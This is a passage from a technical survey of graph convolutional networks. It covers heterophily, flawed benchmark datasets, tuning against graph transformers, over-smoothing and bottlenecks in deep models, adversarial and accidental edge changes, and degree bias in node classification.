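| Share of same-class neighbours (h) | (2h − 1)²d | Accuracy with an exact mix | Accuracy with a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 97.1 | 92.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 73.6 | 67.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |

The "exact mix" column assumes that every node has exactly eight, six or one same-class neighbours out of ten. Real neighbourhoods vary. If each neighbour belongs to the node's class with probability h, some nodes have by chance five or fewer same-class neighbours even at h = 0.8, and averaging misleads the classifier about them. This random mix adds 4h(1 − h)μ²/d to the variance of the average, and the condition becomes

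(2h − 1)² d > 1 + 4h(1 − h) μ²/σ²

Ma and colleagues omit the added variance, so their condition is too lenient. The difference is large when the features are already good. With μ = 3σ, the classifier without the graph is right 99.9 percent of the time. At h = 0.8 the right-hand side rises to 6.8, above the 3.6 on the left, and averaging lowers accuracy to 97.8 percent. *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2021) reaches a matching result for high-dimensional features. Averaging lets a linear classifier separate classes whose means are closer together by a factor of roughly the square root of the average degree, but it can do harm when the graph is noisy and the features are clean.

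The row for h = 0.1 shows why low homophily alone need not hurt a GCN. Nine in ten neighbours belong to the other class, so nodes in class A get an average near −0.8μ and nodes in class B one near 0.8μ. The classes have swapped sides but remain far apart, and the model learns from labelled nodes which side is which. The harmful value is h = 0.5, where neighbours are equally likely to come from either class, so their average carries no information about the node's class.

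A real GCN also includes the node itself in the average. If the node counts as much as each neighbour, the factor (2h − 1)²d becomes

(1 + d(2h − 1))² / (d + 1)

For ten neighbours this gives 4.5 at h = 0.8, 0.8 at h = 0.6 and 4.5 at h = 0.1. The self-loop helps in the first two cases, where a node's own feature points the same way as the average of its neighbours. At h = 0.1 the node's own feature points the opposite way and cancels part of the neighbours' signal. With two neighbours, the self-loop cuts the factor at h = 0.1 from 1.28, a small gain, to 0.12, a large loss.

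Low homophily is usually more harmful when there are more than two classes. If there are C classes and a node's other-class neighbours are spread evenly over the remaining C − 1, averaging multiplies the distance between any two class means by |Ch − 1|/(C − 1) instead of |2h − 1|. The distance then becomes zero at h = 1/C, the chance level for classes of equal size, instead of at h = 1/2. At h = 0, only 1/(C − 1) of the distance remains, because neighbours from other classes reveal little about a node's own class when there are many classes.

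### Bad and good heterophily

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues strengthened the case against GCNs on heterophilic graphs. They built networks of 1,490 nodes in five classes with features from Cora, and varied label homophily while keeping the number of edges almost constant. At a label homophily of 0.7, a GCN reached 84.5 percent accuracy and an MLP reached 71.7 percent. At 0.1, the GCN's accuracy fell to 37.1 percent, while the MLP's was 74.9 percent.

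The multi-class formula gives the same pattern. The nodes have about four neighbours on average. If the other-class neighbours are spread evenly, the factor for five classes is about 1.6 in the network with a label homophily of 0.7 and 0.06 in the one with 0.1. The formula therefore predicts a gain in the first network and a severe loss in the second, though it leaves out self-loops and the variance from the random mix of neighbours.

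Zhu and colleagues propose three changes to the architecture:

- Keep a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours, as GraphSAGE does. GraphSAGE reached 72.9 percent in the network with a label homophily of 0.1, almost twice the GCN's accuracy.
- Use nodes two hops away directly. In a graph with two classes and h = 0.1, a neighbour's neighbour belongs to the node's own class with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.
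- Pass the output of every layer to the final classifier, so that it also sees features from before much averaging.

Their model H2GCN combines the three and reached 76.9 percent at a label homophily of 0.1 and 88.3 at 0.7.

Their results on real networks were less uniform. On Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, three small networks of university web pages, the GCN trailed the MLP by 22 to 26 points. But on Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia articles with label homophily of 0.23 and 0.22, the GCN led by 13 and 7 points. On Actor, with a label homophily of 0.22, it trailed by 5.5 points. Low label homophily could not explain all three outcomes.

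Ma and colleagues argue that a GCN can do well even if a node's neighbours belong to other classes, as long as nodes of the same class have similar neighbourhoods and nodes of different classes have distinguishable ones. They measured this similarity by comparing the classes of two nodes' neighbours, for pairs within a class and pairs from different classes. In the Chameleon dataset, neighbourhoods were generally more similar within a class than between classes. In Actor, the two similarities were almost equal, so neighbours gave the GCN little information for telling classes apart.

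Ma and colleagues also made Cora heterophilic by adding links between classes. They assigned two other classes to each class, then repeatedly picked a random paper and linked it to a paper from one of the two classes assigned to its own. Papers in the first class, for example, got new links only to the second and the seventh. As the researchers added links, label homophily fell from 0.81 to 0.25. The GCN's accuracy first fell, because the new links blurred the old pattern, and then rose as the new pattern became dominant. At a homophily of 0.25, accuracy was 86 percent, higher than on the original Cora. When the new links went to random other classes instead, accuracy only fell.

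The experiment shows that heterophily can be harmless, but not that it usually is. The procedure adds edges using the true labels of all papers, including the test papers, so every added edge carries information about the labels the model has to predict. It also raises the average degree from about 4 to about 22, and more neighbours make any pattern easier to detect.

*When Do Graph Neural Networks Help with Node Classification?* (2023) objects that similar neighbourhoods within a class are not enough, because differences between classes must also exceed differences within them. Ma and colleagues also state that classes need distinguishable neighbourhoods, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis. The 2023 paper's more useful finding is the mid-homophily pitfall, a range of intermediate homophily where averaging leaves nodes harder to tell apart than it does at very low homophily. In the two-class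 model, the bottom of the pitfall is at h = 0.5.

### Faults in the test datasets

Much of the evidence on both sides came from six small datasets with serious faults. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) reported that more than half of the nodes in two of them, Chameleon and Squirrel, were duplicates. In Squirrel, for example, 48 nodes had the same 15 neighbours and exactly the same monthly page traffic, from which the labels are derived. Copies of the same page appeared in both the training and the test data, so a model could label a test node correctly by matching its neighbours to those of a training node.

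Removing the duplicates changed the ranking of models. FSGNN, a model designed for heterophilic graphs, had been the best on both datasets, but its accuracy fell from 77.9 to 40.6 percent on Chameleon and from 68.9 to 35.9 percent on Squirrel. The GCN still beat a network that did not use the graph, by 4.2 points on Chameleon and 2.9 on Squirrel, but results varied by about as much between data splits. Ma and colleagues had reported leads of 20 and 23 points on the versions with duplicates.

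The strongest evidence against the GCN came from Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, which have only 183 to 251 nodes each, and one class in Texas has a single member. Small datasets do not fully explain the harm, though. *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (2024) compares a plain GCN with an MLP on networks with thousands of nodes. On Blog, where label homophily is 0.40, the GCN reached 77.3 percent and the MLP 93.1 percent. On Flickr, where label homophily is 0.24, the GCN reached 69.1 percent and the MLP 89.4 percent.

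Platonov and colleagues collected five new networks. In Roman-Empire, the nodes are words in a Wikipedia article, the edges join words that are adjacent or grammatically linked, and the label is a word's grammatical role. Amazon-Ratings links products that customers buy together, and the label is a product's average rating. Minesweeper is a grid of cells, some of which hide mines. Tolokers links crowd workers who worked on the same task, and Questions links users of a question-answering site.

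| Dataset | Label homophily | Adjusted homophily | Without the graph | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 0.05 | −0.05 | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 0.38 | 0.14 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Minesweeper | 0.68 | 0.01 | 50.9 | 89.8 |
| Tolokers | 0.59 | 0.09 | 73.0 | 83.6 |
| Questions | 0.84 | 0.02 | 70.3 | 76.1 |

The first two rows give accuracy. The other three give ROC AUC, the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a random positive node above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50. Adjusted homophily is the share of same-class edges minus the share expected by chance, rescaled so that 1 still means perfect homophily. The correction matters for the Questions dataset because 97 percent of its users belong to one class, so most edges would join users of the same class by chance alone.

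Labels alone don't explain why the graph helps on Minesweeper. Mines are placed at random, so the labels of a cell's neighbours give almost no information about whether it holds a mine. But the features of many cells count the mines next to them, so the features of neighbouring cells do carry that information. Using the graph therefore raises the score from 50.9 to 89.8. The two-class model excludes this effect because it assumes that a node's feature depends only on the node's own class.

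Standard graph networks almost always beat the models built for heterophily, taking 13 of the 15 top-three places across the five datasets. The best results usually came from models that keep a node's own vector separate from its neighbours', which supports the first of Zhu and colleagues' changes.

### What counts as a GCN

Published accuracies for "a GCN" on Roman-Empire range from 36 to 91 percent. The plain model in *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* reaches 36.2 percent, far below the MLP's 62.1. Platonov and colleagues' version reaches 73.7. It adds a small MLP after each averaging step, and skip connections carry each layer's input past the averaging to its output.

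*Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2024) reports the highest figure, 91.3 percent. Its layers can add the node's own vector, multiplied by a separate learned weight matrix, to the average. This residual connection gives a layer separate weights for a node and its neighbours, as in GraphSAGE. Without it, the tuned model fell to 74.8 percent. The result therefore shows that a GCN can handle heterophily with a small addition, not that the 2016 layer can do so alone.

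On the citation networks, the gains came from tuning alone. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, layer width, number of layers and dropout rate. On Cora, with the original 20 labels per class, this raised the GCN's accuracy from 81.6 to 85.1 percent without residual connections or normalisation (rescaling the values inside each layer).

### The GCN in 2025 and 2026

Graph transformers let every node exchange information with any other node instead of only with its neighbours, and many papers had reported large gains from them. Luo and colleagues tested whether graph transformers had overtaken older models. They retuned seven kinds of transformer and three older networks (GCN, GraphSAGE and graph attention networks) over the same range of settings on 18 datasets. The best model was one of the three older networks on 17 datasets, and the tuned GCN alone beat every transformer on 13.

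| Dataset | GCN before tuning | GCN after tuning | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| Squirrel, without duplicates | 38.7 | 45.0 | 42.7 |
| Roman-Empire | 73.7 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| ogbn-arxiv (169,343 papers) | 71.7 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| ogbn-products (2.4 million products) | 75.6 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| Pokec (1.6 million users) | 75.5 | 86.3 | 86.1 |

Many of these margins are smaller than the spread between runs, so it is safer to say that tuned GCNs match transformers than that they beat them. It is more certain that earlier comparisons set tuned new models against undertuned old ones. *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) lists a lack of tuning among the main faults in its field, and notes that many papers test on heterophilic datasets that are not hard. It re-tested 11 tuned models on groups of datasets, and classes only the difficult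 ones as "malignant" or "ambiguous" heterophily.

A model may not need to learn the averaging. In *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026) compute summaries of each node's neighbourhood once, such as the mean, sum or maximum at several distances, and train an ordinary MLP on these and the node's own features. The MLP rivalled or beat the best graph networks and transformers on 12 of 14 benchmarks, often with the mean alone. The exceptions were Minesweeper and Roman-Empire, where the best graph networks have 10 to 15 layers with residual connections.

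The new method builds on the Simple Graph Convolution, which also fixes the averaging in advance, but it keeps a node's own features and the neighbours' features at each distance in separate columns, so the classifier can ignore the neighbours where they mislead. Most of the useful information in these benchmarks lies within two hops, so they are weak tests of more elaborate methods.

A similar approach uses TabPFN, a model pre-trained to make predictions from tables. *Can TabPFN Compete with GNNs for Node Classification via Graph Tabularization?* (2025) gives it columns computed from the graph. On Chameleon and Squirrel with duplicates removed, TabPFN reached 49.1 and 46.7 percent, against 46.3 and 45.0 for Luo and colleagues' tuned GCN. Results on Chameleon vary by about four points between runs, so TabPFN's lead there is uncertain.

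Language models compete with GCNs when nodes have text, as papers and products do. They can predict a label directly from a description of the node and its links, or turn each node's text into features for a graph network. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that direct prediction works for small graphs with simple structures but gets worse as graphs grow. According to the survey, combining language models with graph networks is the most powerful approach for graphs with text.

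*A Comprehensive Analysis on LLM-based Node Classification Algorithms* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches under equal conditions. With few labels, a GCN using simple word-based features averaged 71.8 percent over nine datasets, while Mistral-7B, a small open language model from 2023, averaged 65.8 percent when fine-tuned on the nodes' text alone. A GCN using Mistral-7B's representations of the text as features averaged 78.5 percent. With plentiful labels, the better features helped less, raising the GCN's average from 76.4 to 81.1 percent over ten datasets.

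The averages combine datasets with very different results. Better text features raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.4 to 88.2 percent on a network of computer products and from 82.3 to 83.3 on Cora, but did not raise it on Pubmed. With 60 percent of Pubmed's papers labelled, RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, reached 94.8 percent from the text alone, against 89.0 for the GCN with word-based features. This fits the earlier result that edges add almost nothing on Pubmed when labels are plentiful.

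Giving a language model information about a graph's structure may not help it much. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) compares language models with and without this information. Accuracy was 83.45 percent with it and 83.87 percent without it on a network of products, and 75.65 percent with it and 75.41 percent without it on a network of arXiv papers. Neither difference was statistically significant, although three runs per setting could easily miss a difference of half a percentage point.

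## Adding layers and changing edges

A two-layer GCN uses information only from nodes within two hops of the one it is classifying, and it treats every recorded link as correct. Adding layers lets it use more distant nodes but usually lowers its accuracy. Wrong or missing links also lower accuracy, and how much depends heavily on which links are affected.

Kipf and Welling tested networks of up to ten layers on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Unlike in their main experiments, they used all the labels and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the papers serves once as the test set. Networks with two or three layers were the most accurate. Beyond seven layers, training became difficult unless the network had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output:

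H(l+1) = σ(Â H(l) W(l)) + H(l)

Kipf and Welling attributed the problems of deeper networks to each prediction drawing on a larger neighbourhood, and to overfitting from the additional weights. Li, Han and Wu soon proposed another cause, now known as over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all nodes alike.

### Why repeated averaging leaves only degree

Multiplying by Â scales the component of a signal at each eigenvalue λ̂ by 1 − λ̂, so k multiplications scale it by (1 − λ̂)^k. Every factor 1 − λ̂ lies strictly between −1 and 1, except at λ̂ = 0, where it equals 1. All other components therefore fade. A connected graph has only one eigenvector with λ̂ = 0, and its entry for node i is proportional to √(d_i + 1). Multiplying it by Â leaves it unchanged:

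Σ_j √(d_j + 1) / √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)) = (d_i + 1) / √(d_i + 1) = √(d_i + 1), with j running over node i and its neighbours

The value at node i therefore approaches c√(d_i + 1), where c is the same for every node. The starting signal affects only c. In the six-node graph of two triangles joined by the edge 3–4, suppose that nodes 1, 2 and 3 start at 1 and the others at 0.

| Multiplications by Â | Nodes 1 and 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Nodes 5 and 6 |
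|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.876 | 0.821 | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| 8 | 0.637 | 0.656 | 0.437 | 0.310 |
| 32 | 0.478 | 0.549 | 0.543 | 0.469 |
| limit | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.473 |

After two multiplications the triangles are still easy to tell apart. After 32, node 1 is closer to node 5 in the other triangle than to node 3 in its own, because nodes 1 and 5 have the same degree. With each multiplication, the component that separates the triangles shrinks to 0.86 times its previous size. More links between the triangles would make it shrink faster.

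Li and colleagues proved this limit for repeated smoothing without weights or non-linear functions. In a graph with several connected parts, each part has its own constant. Their text correctly gives the limit as proportional to the square root of the degree, but the formula in their theorem has the inverse square root.

They also ran untrained GCNs with one to five layers on the karate club network. Two layers separated the two classes fairly well, while three or more mixed them. On Cora, a trained GCN's accuracy rose from 70.8 percent with one layer to 79.8 percent with two, so some smoothing is useful.

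Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, extended the result to GCNs with weights and ReLU. They measured how far a table of node representations is from the set of tables that carry no information except degree and connected part. Let s be the largest singular value of any weight matrix, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. Let r be the largest absolute eigenvalue of Â other than 1. Then

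distance after l layers ≤ (s r)^l × distance at the start

Averaging multiplies the distance by at most r, and the weights multiply it by at most s. ReLU cannot increase the distance, because the surviving eigenvector has no negative entries. If s r is below 1, the distance shrinks exponentially as layers are added. In the six-node graph r is 0.86, so this happens whenever s is below 1.16. If s is below 1, all values also shrink to zero.

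The bound is one-sided. When s r exceeds 1, it grows with depth and no longer guarantees collapse, so a network with large enough weights could keep its nodes distinct. The theorem therefore does not settle whether over-smoothing is why trained networks perform poorly.

### Smoothing or failed training

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that deep GCNs fail mainly because they are hard to train. Training sends an error signal backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies it. If most of these multiplications shrink the signal, the early layers receive almost none of it and hardly learn. This problem, known as vanishing gradients, also affects deep MLPs.

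Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, split a GCN layer into its three steps (averaging, weights and ReLU) and measured how alike the nodes became in 128-layer networks with some steps removed. Differences between nodes shrank exponentially whenever the network had both weights and ReLU, even without averaging. They shrank much more slowly with averaging alone. In the full network, nearly all values had fallen to zero after a few layers. Park and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual method of choosing random starting weights, which Kipf and Welling also used and which suits ReLU poorly.

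They then trained GCNs of up to 1,024 layers on eight datasets, with lower limits on the two largest. Residual connections combined with batch normalisation kept accuracy stable as depth grew. Accuracy was still highest with few layers on many datasets, but it improved with depth on Squirrel, Chameleon and ogbn-arxiv.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. They gave every node the same features to imitate complete over-smoothing, and the GCN still reached at least 91.3 percent of its normal accuracy on five datasets. But a GCN collapses to values proportional to √(d_i + 1), not to identical features. Oono and Suzuki prove that no further layer can restore the lost differences in that limit. When features are identical, Â can still turn them into unequal values if node degrees differ, so the network can recover information about the graph's structure. The experiment shows that a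 GCN can classify many nodes from links alone, but not that it can recover after collapse.

Averaging also contributes to the training problem. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (Arroyo, Gravina et al., 2025) shows that a GCN layer without ReLU stretches or shrinks a signal by factors that are each the absolute value of an eigenvalue of Â times a singular value of the weight matrix. No eigenvalue of Â exceeds 1 in absolute value, so a GCN loses the signal faster than an MLP with the same weights. In the six-node graph the squared eigenvalues average 0.30, so if the signal has no preferred direction, its squared magnitude after a GCN layer is about 30 percent of what it would be after an MLP layer.

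Arroyo and colleagues changed the layer so that it carries each node's previous values forward at nearly full strength, much as a residual connection does. Accuracy on Cora then held up as they added layers.

*Backward Oversmoothing* (Keriven, 2025) describes a training failure that MLPs do not share. In a very deep GCN, the last layers receive almost the same representation for every node, so they can only produce almost the same output for every node. The last layer quickly learns the best such output, which makes the errors average out to zero. Backpropagation also smooths the error signal, leaving little more than that average. Every layer then receives a signal near zero, and training stalls while the loss is still high.

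Keriven proves that an MLP need not stall in this way, and that the gradients can stay large despite backward smoothing until the last layer has settled. The proofs do not carry over directly to a GCN, because they assume a true average over neighbours and a smooth non-linear function, whereas a GCN uses Â and ReLU. They still cast doubt on the idea that smoothing and failed training are rival explanations, because in the setting they cover, smoothing causes training to fail.

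Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure smoothing. A common measure, the Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared differences between the representations of linked nodes. It falls when nodes become alike, but also when all values shrink. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, doubled the weights of GCNs on Cora, and the energy grew with depth instead of collapsing. They note that doubling the weights only rescales the representations, so the classes stay as separable as before.

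Dividing the energy by the overall size of the values gave a nearly flat curve, which they interpret as rescaling without smoothing. That conclusion is too strong for a GCN. Even after complete smoothing, its values still differ between linked nodes of unequal degree, so the ratio need not fall to zero.

In *Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) suspect a third cause, that distant nodes are often uninformative. They tuned and trained GCNs at several depths, along with networks designed to resist smoothing. One of these, GCNII, mixes a share of each node's initial representation into every layer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

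| Dataset and model | 2 layers | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 77.1 | 74.3 | 36.0 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Cora, GCNII | 76.3 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 75.5 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 58.1 | 18.1 |
| Citeseer, GCNII | 76.0 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Roman-Empire, GCN | 41.5 | 27.3 | 18.7 | 16.5 | 14.6 |
| Roman-Empire, GCNII | 56.9 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 58.0 |

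The GCN's identical scores on Cora at 16 and 64 layers suggest that it gave every paper the same class. On Roman-Empire, where neighbouring words rarely share a label, accuracy fell before the representations became alike, so smoothing cannot explain the early losses. GCNII avoids the collapse on all three datasets, but on Cora and Citeseer 64 layers gain at most 1.6 points over two. Preventing the collapse therefore helps mainly when distant nodes carry useful information.

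Some researchers still defend smoothing as an explanation for the accuracy lost with depth. In *Aggregation Dispersion*, Ed-dib and Aboussalah (2026) use only the graph to compute how much the sets of nodes that feed into different representations still differ after k layers. Over 14 model configurations and 11 datasets, this measure had an average absolute correlation of 0.72 with accuracy across depths, the highest of eight measures. The correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because the measure can only fall with depth and accuracy usually falls too.

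Ed-dib and Aboussalah also prove that the number reaches zero exactly when every node draws on the same mixture of nodes. They add that representations can collapse earlier, depending on the initial features, the learned weights and the non-linear functions. The graph alone therefore does not determine the depth at which a GCN collapses.

Recent work on new architectures still attributes the problems of deep GCNs to over-smoothing. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026) treats over-smoothing as a problem that better training alone cannot remove. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) proves, for an exactly solvable random-graph model, that residual connections are necessary to avoid over-smoothing and to benefit from depth. Researchers who disagree about why deep GCNs fail therefore recommend much the same remedy.

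### Bottlenecks

Adding layers can also fail because the number of nodes within K hops can grow exponentially with K, while the vector that must hold their information has a fixed length. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, call the resulting loss over-squashing. They built binary trees in which the root's label depended on matching it with the right leaf. A GCN fitted the training data perfectly up to a depth of three, but at a depth of four it reached only 70 percent training accuracy, even though it had seen the examples tens of thousands of times. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, trace the loss to edges with negative curvature, roughly those that join two regions with few other routes between them, like the edge 3–4 in the six-node graph.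 They propose rewiring the graph around such edges. It is doubtful that this helps node classification. Alon and Yahav say that citation and social networks usually pose short-range problems, and Kormann and colleagues found no consistent gain from three rewiring methods. *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (2026) reports consistent gains on Cornell and Texas, but these are very small networks of web pages, and results on them are hard to trust.

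### How one edge can change a node's class

Edges can change by accident as well as through deliberate rewiring, and a node with few neighbours can then receive a different class even though its own features stay the same. Suppose a linear two-layer GCN computes a weighted sum of one number per node, using the weights in Â², and assigns a node to class A if the sum is positive and to class B if it is negative. In the six-node graph, nodes 1 and 2 have the number 1 and nodes 4, 5 and 6 have −1. Node 3 is harder to classify because its own number is negative, while two of its three neighbours have positive numbers.

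| Node 3's own number | Original graph | Edge 3–4 removed | Edge 3–5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.03 (B) | 0.33 (A) | −0.27 (B) |
| −0.5 | 0.11 (A) | 0.50 (A) | −0.13 (B) |

Removing the edge 3–4 cuts node 3 off from the other triangle. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 then have equal weights of 1/3, so the positive numbers of nodes 1 and 2 outweigh node 3's −1. Adding the edge 3–5 instead raises the combined weight of nodes 4, 5 and 6 from 0.27 to 0.44 and lowers that of nodes 1 and 2 from 0.53 to 0.45. If node 3's number is −0.5, this change moves it from A to B.

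The edge matters so much because node 3 has only three neighbours. In a network where every node has 99 neighbours, each neighbour supplies 1 percent of a node's average in one layer, so one edge can change the class only if the sum was already very close to zero. With two layers, the edge 3–5 also has an indirect effect. It raises node 3's degree, which reduces the weight node 1 gives to node 3, even though node 1's own edges have not changed.

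### Random errors and deliberate changes

The two-class model of the previous section shows why the choice of edges matters more than their number. If a node has ten neighbours, eight of them from its own class, averaging over the neighbours gives 97.1 percent accuracy, compared with 84.1 percent from the node's own feature alone. Adding links to two random nodes, typically one from each class, lowers accuracy to 95.8 percent. If both links instead go to nodes of the other class, accuracy falls to 87.6 percent, and six such links would cancel the neighbours' signal.

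Random link errors have a similarly mild effect over a whole network with two equally large classes. Averaging multiplies the squared signal-to-noise ratio by (2h − 1)²d, where h is the share of same-class neighbours and d is the degree. Deleting a random share q of all links lowers d but leaves h unchanged on average, so it multiplies this factor by 1 − q. Adding random false links equal to a share f of the existing ones raises d but pulls h towards one half, so it divides the factor by 1 + f. Deleting 10 percent of the links therefore does almost the same damage as adding 10 percent false ones. With ten neighbours and h = 0.8, losing a tenth of the links lowers accuracy from 97.1 to 96.4 percent, and losing half lowers it to 91.0 percent.

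Deliberate changes are far more harmful. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) altered citation networks to make a GCN misclassify chosen papers. For each paper, they limited the number of changes to links or words to its degree plus two, and required the changes to keep the overall pattern of degrees and words plausible. They chose the changes using a linear two-layer model that multiplies the features by Â², as in the example above.

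A GCN trained on the unaltered networks classified about nine in ten of the chosen papers correctly, but almost none after the attack. When the researchers instead linked each paper to random papers from other classes, the GCN still classified about six in ten correctly. Even these random links were worse than ordinary recording errors, because every one connected papers from different classes.

Lowering accuracy over a whole network takes more changes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) altered about 5 percent of the links before training. This raised the GCN's error rate by several percentage points on citation networks, and in some settings the GCN became less accurate than a simple model that ignored the links. The same number of less carefully planned changes did much less harm.

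These are worst cases, because the attackers knew the graph, the features and the training labels, and searched for the most damaging edits. An outsider who can only create a few links from new accounts has fewer options, and accidental errors are not chosen to do damage. However, the attackers did not need access to the trained GCN, because edits chosen with the linear model also made the GCN misclassify nodes.

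Researchers have proposed many defences. Some remove links between nodes with dissimilar features, others reduce the influence of a few odd neighbours on the average, and others change the training. The original tests mostly used attacks designed against an undefended GCN. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) re-tested seven popular defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences were no better than an ordinary GCN, or only marginally better. A defence tested only against fixed attacks therefore offers little assurance against an attacker who knows about it.

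### Missing and false links in real records

Recorded networks always differ somewhat from the relationships they are meant to describe. People have friends who are not on the same platform, and databases sometimes merge two people with the same name. If links are missing at random, a GCN should lose little accuracy on average in a network with many links per node. Some training methods even delete random links on purpose, including DropEdge, one of the remedies for over-smoothing that Park and colleagues tested.

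The average hides large effects on particular nodes. A node that loses one of two links loses half of the information from its neighbours, and a node that loses its only link is left with just its own features. The model then applies weights learned mostly from averaged features to a single, noisier set. On such a node, a GCN can do worse than an MLP, whose weights were trained on unaveraged features.

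Errors are also often not random. A merged record gives one node a whole set of neighbours from another part of the network, which is closer to a deliberate attack than to scattered noise. Missing links can do as much damage if they are mostly of one kind. For example, if a platform records links between colleagues but not between relatives, both the number and the mix of neighbours change, so h can fall as well as d.

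The effect of errors also depends on when they occur. If the training graph has the same kind of errors as the graph the model is later used on, the model can partly adapt, for instance by learning to rely less on patterns that the false links blur. If records get worse only after training, the weights no longer fit the neighbourhoods the model applies them to.

Accuracy on a carefully cleaned benchmark is a poor guide to how a model will perform on a graph with unreliable edges. A more useful check is to randomly delete or add a few percent of the edges, several times, and count how often each node's predicted class changes. This check needs no labels, so it can cover every node. It gives a minimum estimate of the instability, because real errors may follow a pattern that random changes miss. It also indicates what to expect when someone deletes edges to reduce bias, since those deletions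 change the same averages over neighbors.

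## Why nodes with few neighbours are classified worse

A GCN usually misclassifies nodes with few neighbours more often than nodes with many, at least where linked nodes tend to share a label. Researchers call this degree bias. Changing a single edge can also easily alter a GCN's prediction for a node with few neighbours.

### Error by degree

Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained GCNs on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Reddit and found that the error rate fell steeply as node degree rose from its lowest values. The great majority of nodes have few neighbours. In Cora, about 96 percent of the papers have ten or fewer.

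Nodes with few neighbours are often, but not always, classified worse. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy on the fifth of test nodes with the most neighbours and the fifth with the fewest. The table gives some of their results in percent, with differences in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | Most neighbours | Fewest neighbours | Difference |
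|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | attention network | 81.8 | 76.1 | +5.7 |
| Citeseer | attention network | 77.5 | 64.3 | +13.3 |
| Elec-Computers | GCN | 86.8 | 66.5 | +20.3 |
| Amazon-Ratings | GCN | 43.1 | 47.4 | −4.3 |
| Tolokers | GCN | 74.7 | 83.4 | −8.8 |

These gaps do not all come from averaging over neighbours. On Elec-Computers, a network of computer products, GraphSAGE and the attention network had gaps of 20.6 and 21.5 points, and DeepWalk, which does no such averaging and ignores the products' text, had a gap of 21.0. Products with few links may be harder to classify for other reasons, for instance because they belong to rarer categories. An MLP, which ignores links, would help test this, but the benchmark does not include one.

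The Tolokers result has a simpler explanation. In this dataset, the label is whether a crowd worker was banned, and most workers were not. The attention network scored 72.13 percent on high-degree workers in all five runs, which suggests that it labelled them all as not banned. If so, about 28 percent of high-degree workers had been banned, compared with roughly 17 percent of low-degree workers. A model that learned nothing from the graph would then show a similar reversal.

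### Distance from labelled nodes

Tang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to labelled neighbours. In all four of their networks, high-degree nodes were much more likely to have at least one. Chance alone would produce this pattern. If 140 of Cora's 2,708 papers have labels and each neighbour is equally likely to be one of them, a paper with one neighbour has a 5 percent chance of having a labelled one, and a paper with 20 neighbours has a 65 percent chance. A labelled neighbour helps because training fits the weights to the neighbourhoods of labelled nodes, and a node next to a labelled node shares part of its neighbourhood.

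They also prove that a node's final representation responds more strongly to the features of the labelled nodes when the node has more neighbours. A node with degree d receives d messages, and the GCN's normalisation divides each by √d, so the total grows in proportion to √d. A node with 16 neighbours therefore responds four times as strongly as a node with one. The proof covers an untrained GCN and assumes that neighbours are effectively random, and it does not bound the error rate.

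Degree may partly be a proxy for closeness to labelled nodes. *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives each node a label proximity score, which sums its closeness to every labelled node over all paths, with less weight on longer ones. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, this score tracked accuracy more consistently than degree did. Degree mattered little for APPNP, a model that spreads information well beyond two hops. The effect of label position shrank when 60 percent of the nodes had labels, because nearly every test node then had a labelled node within two hops.

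*Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) supports this account with a theoretical guarantee on accuracy that is weaker for groups of nodes whose averaged features are far from those of the training nodes. It also notes that a training node close to many test nodes can shift their predictions towards its own class, so a nearby label does not always help.

### Eleven explanations

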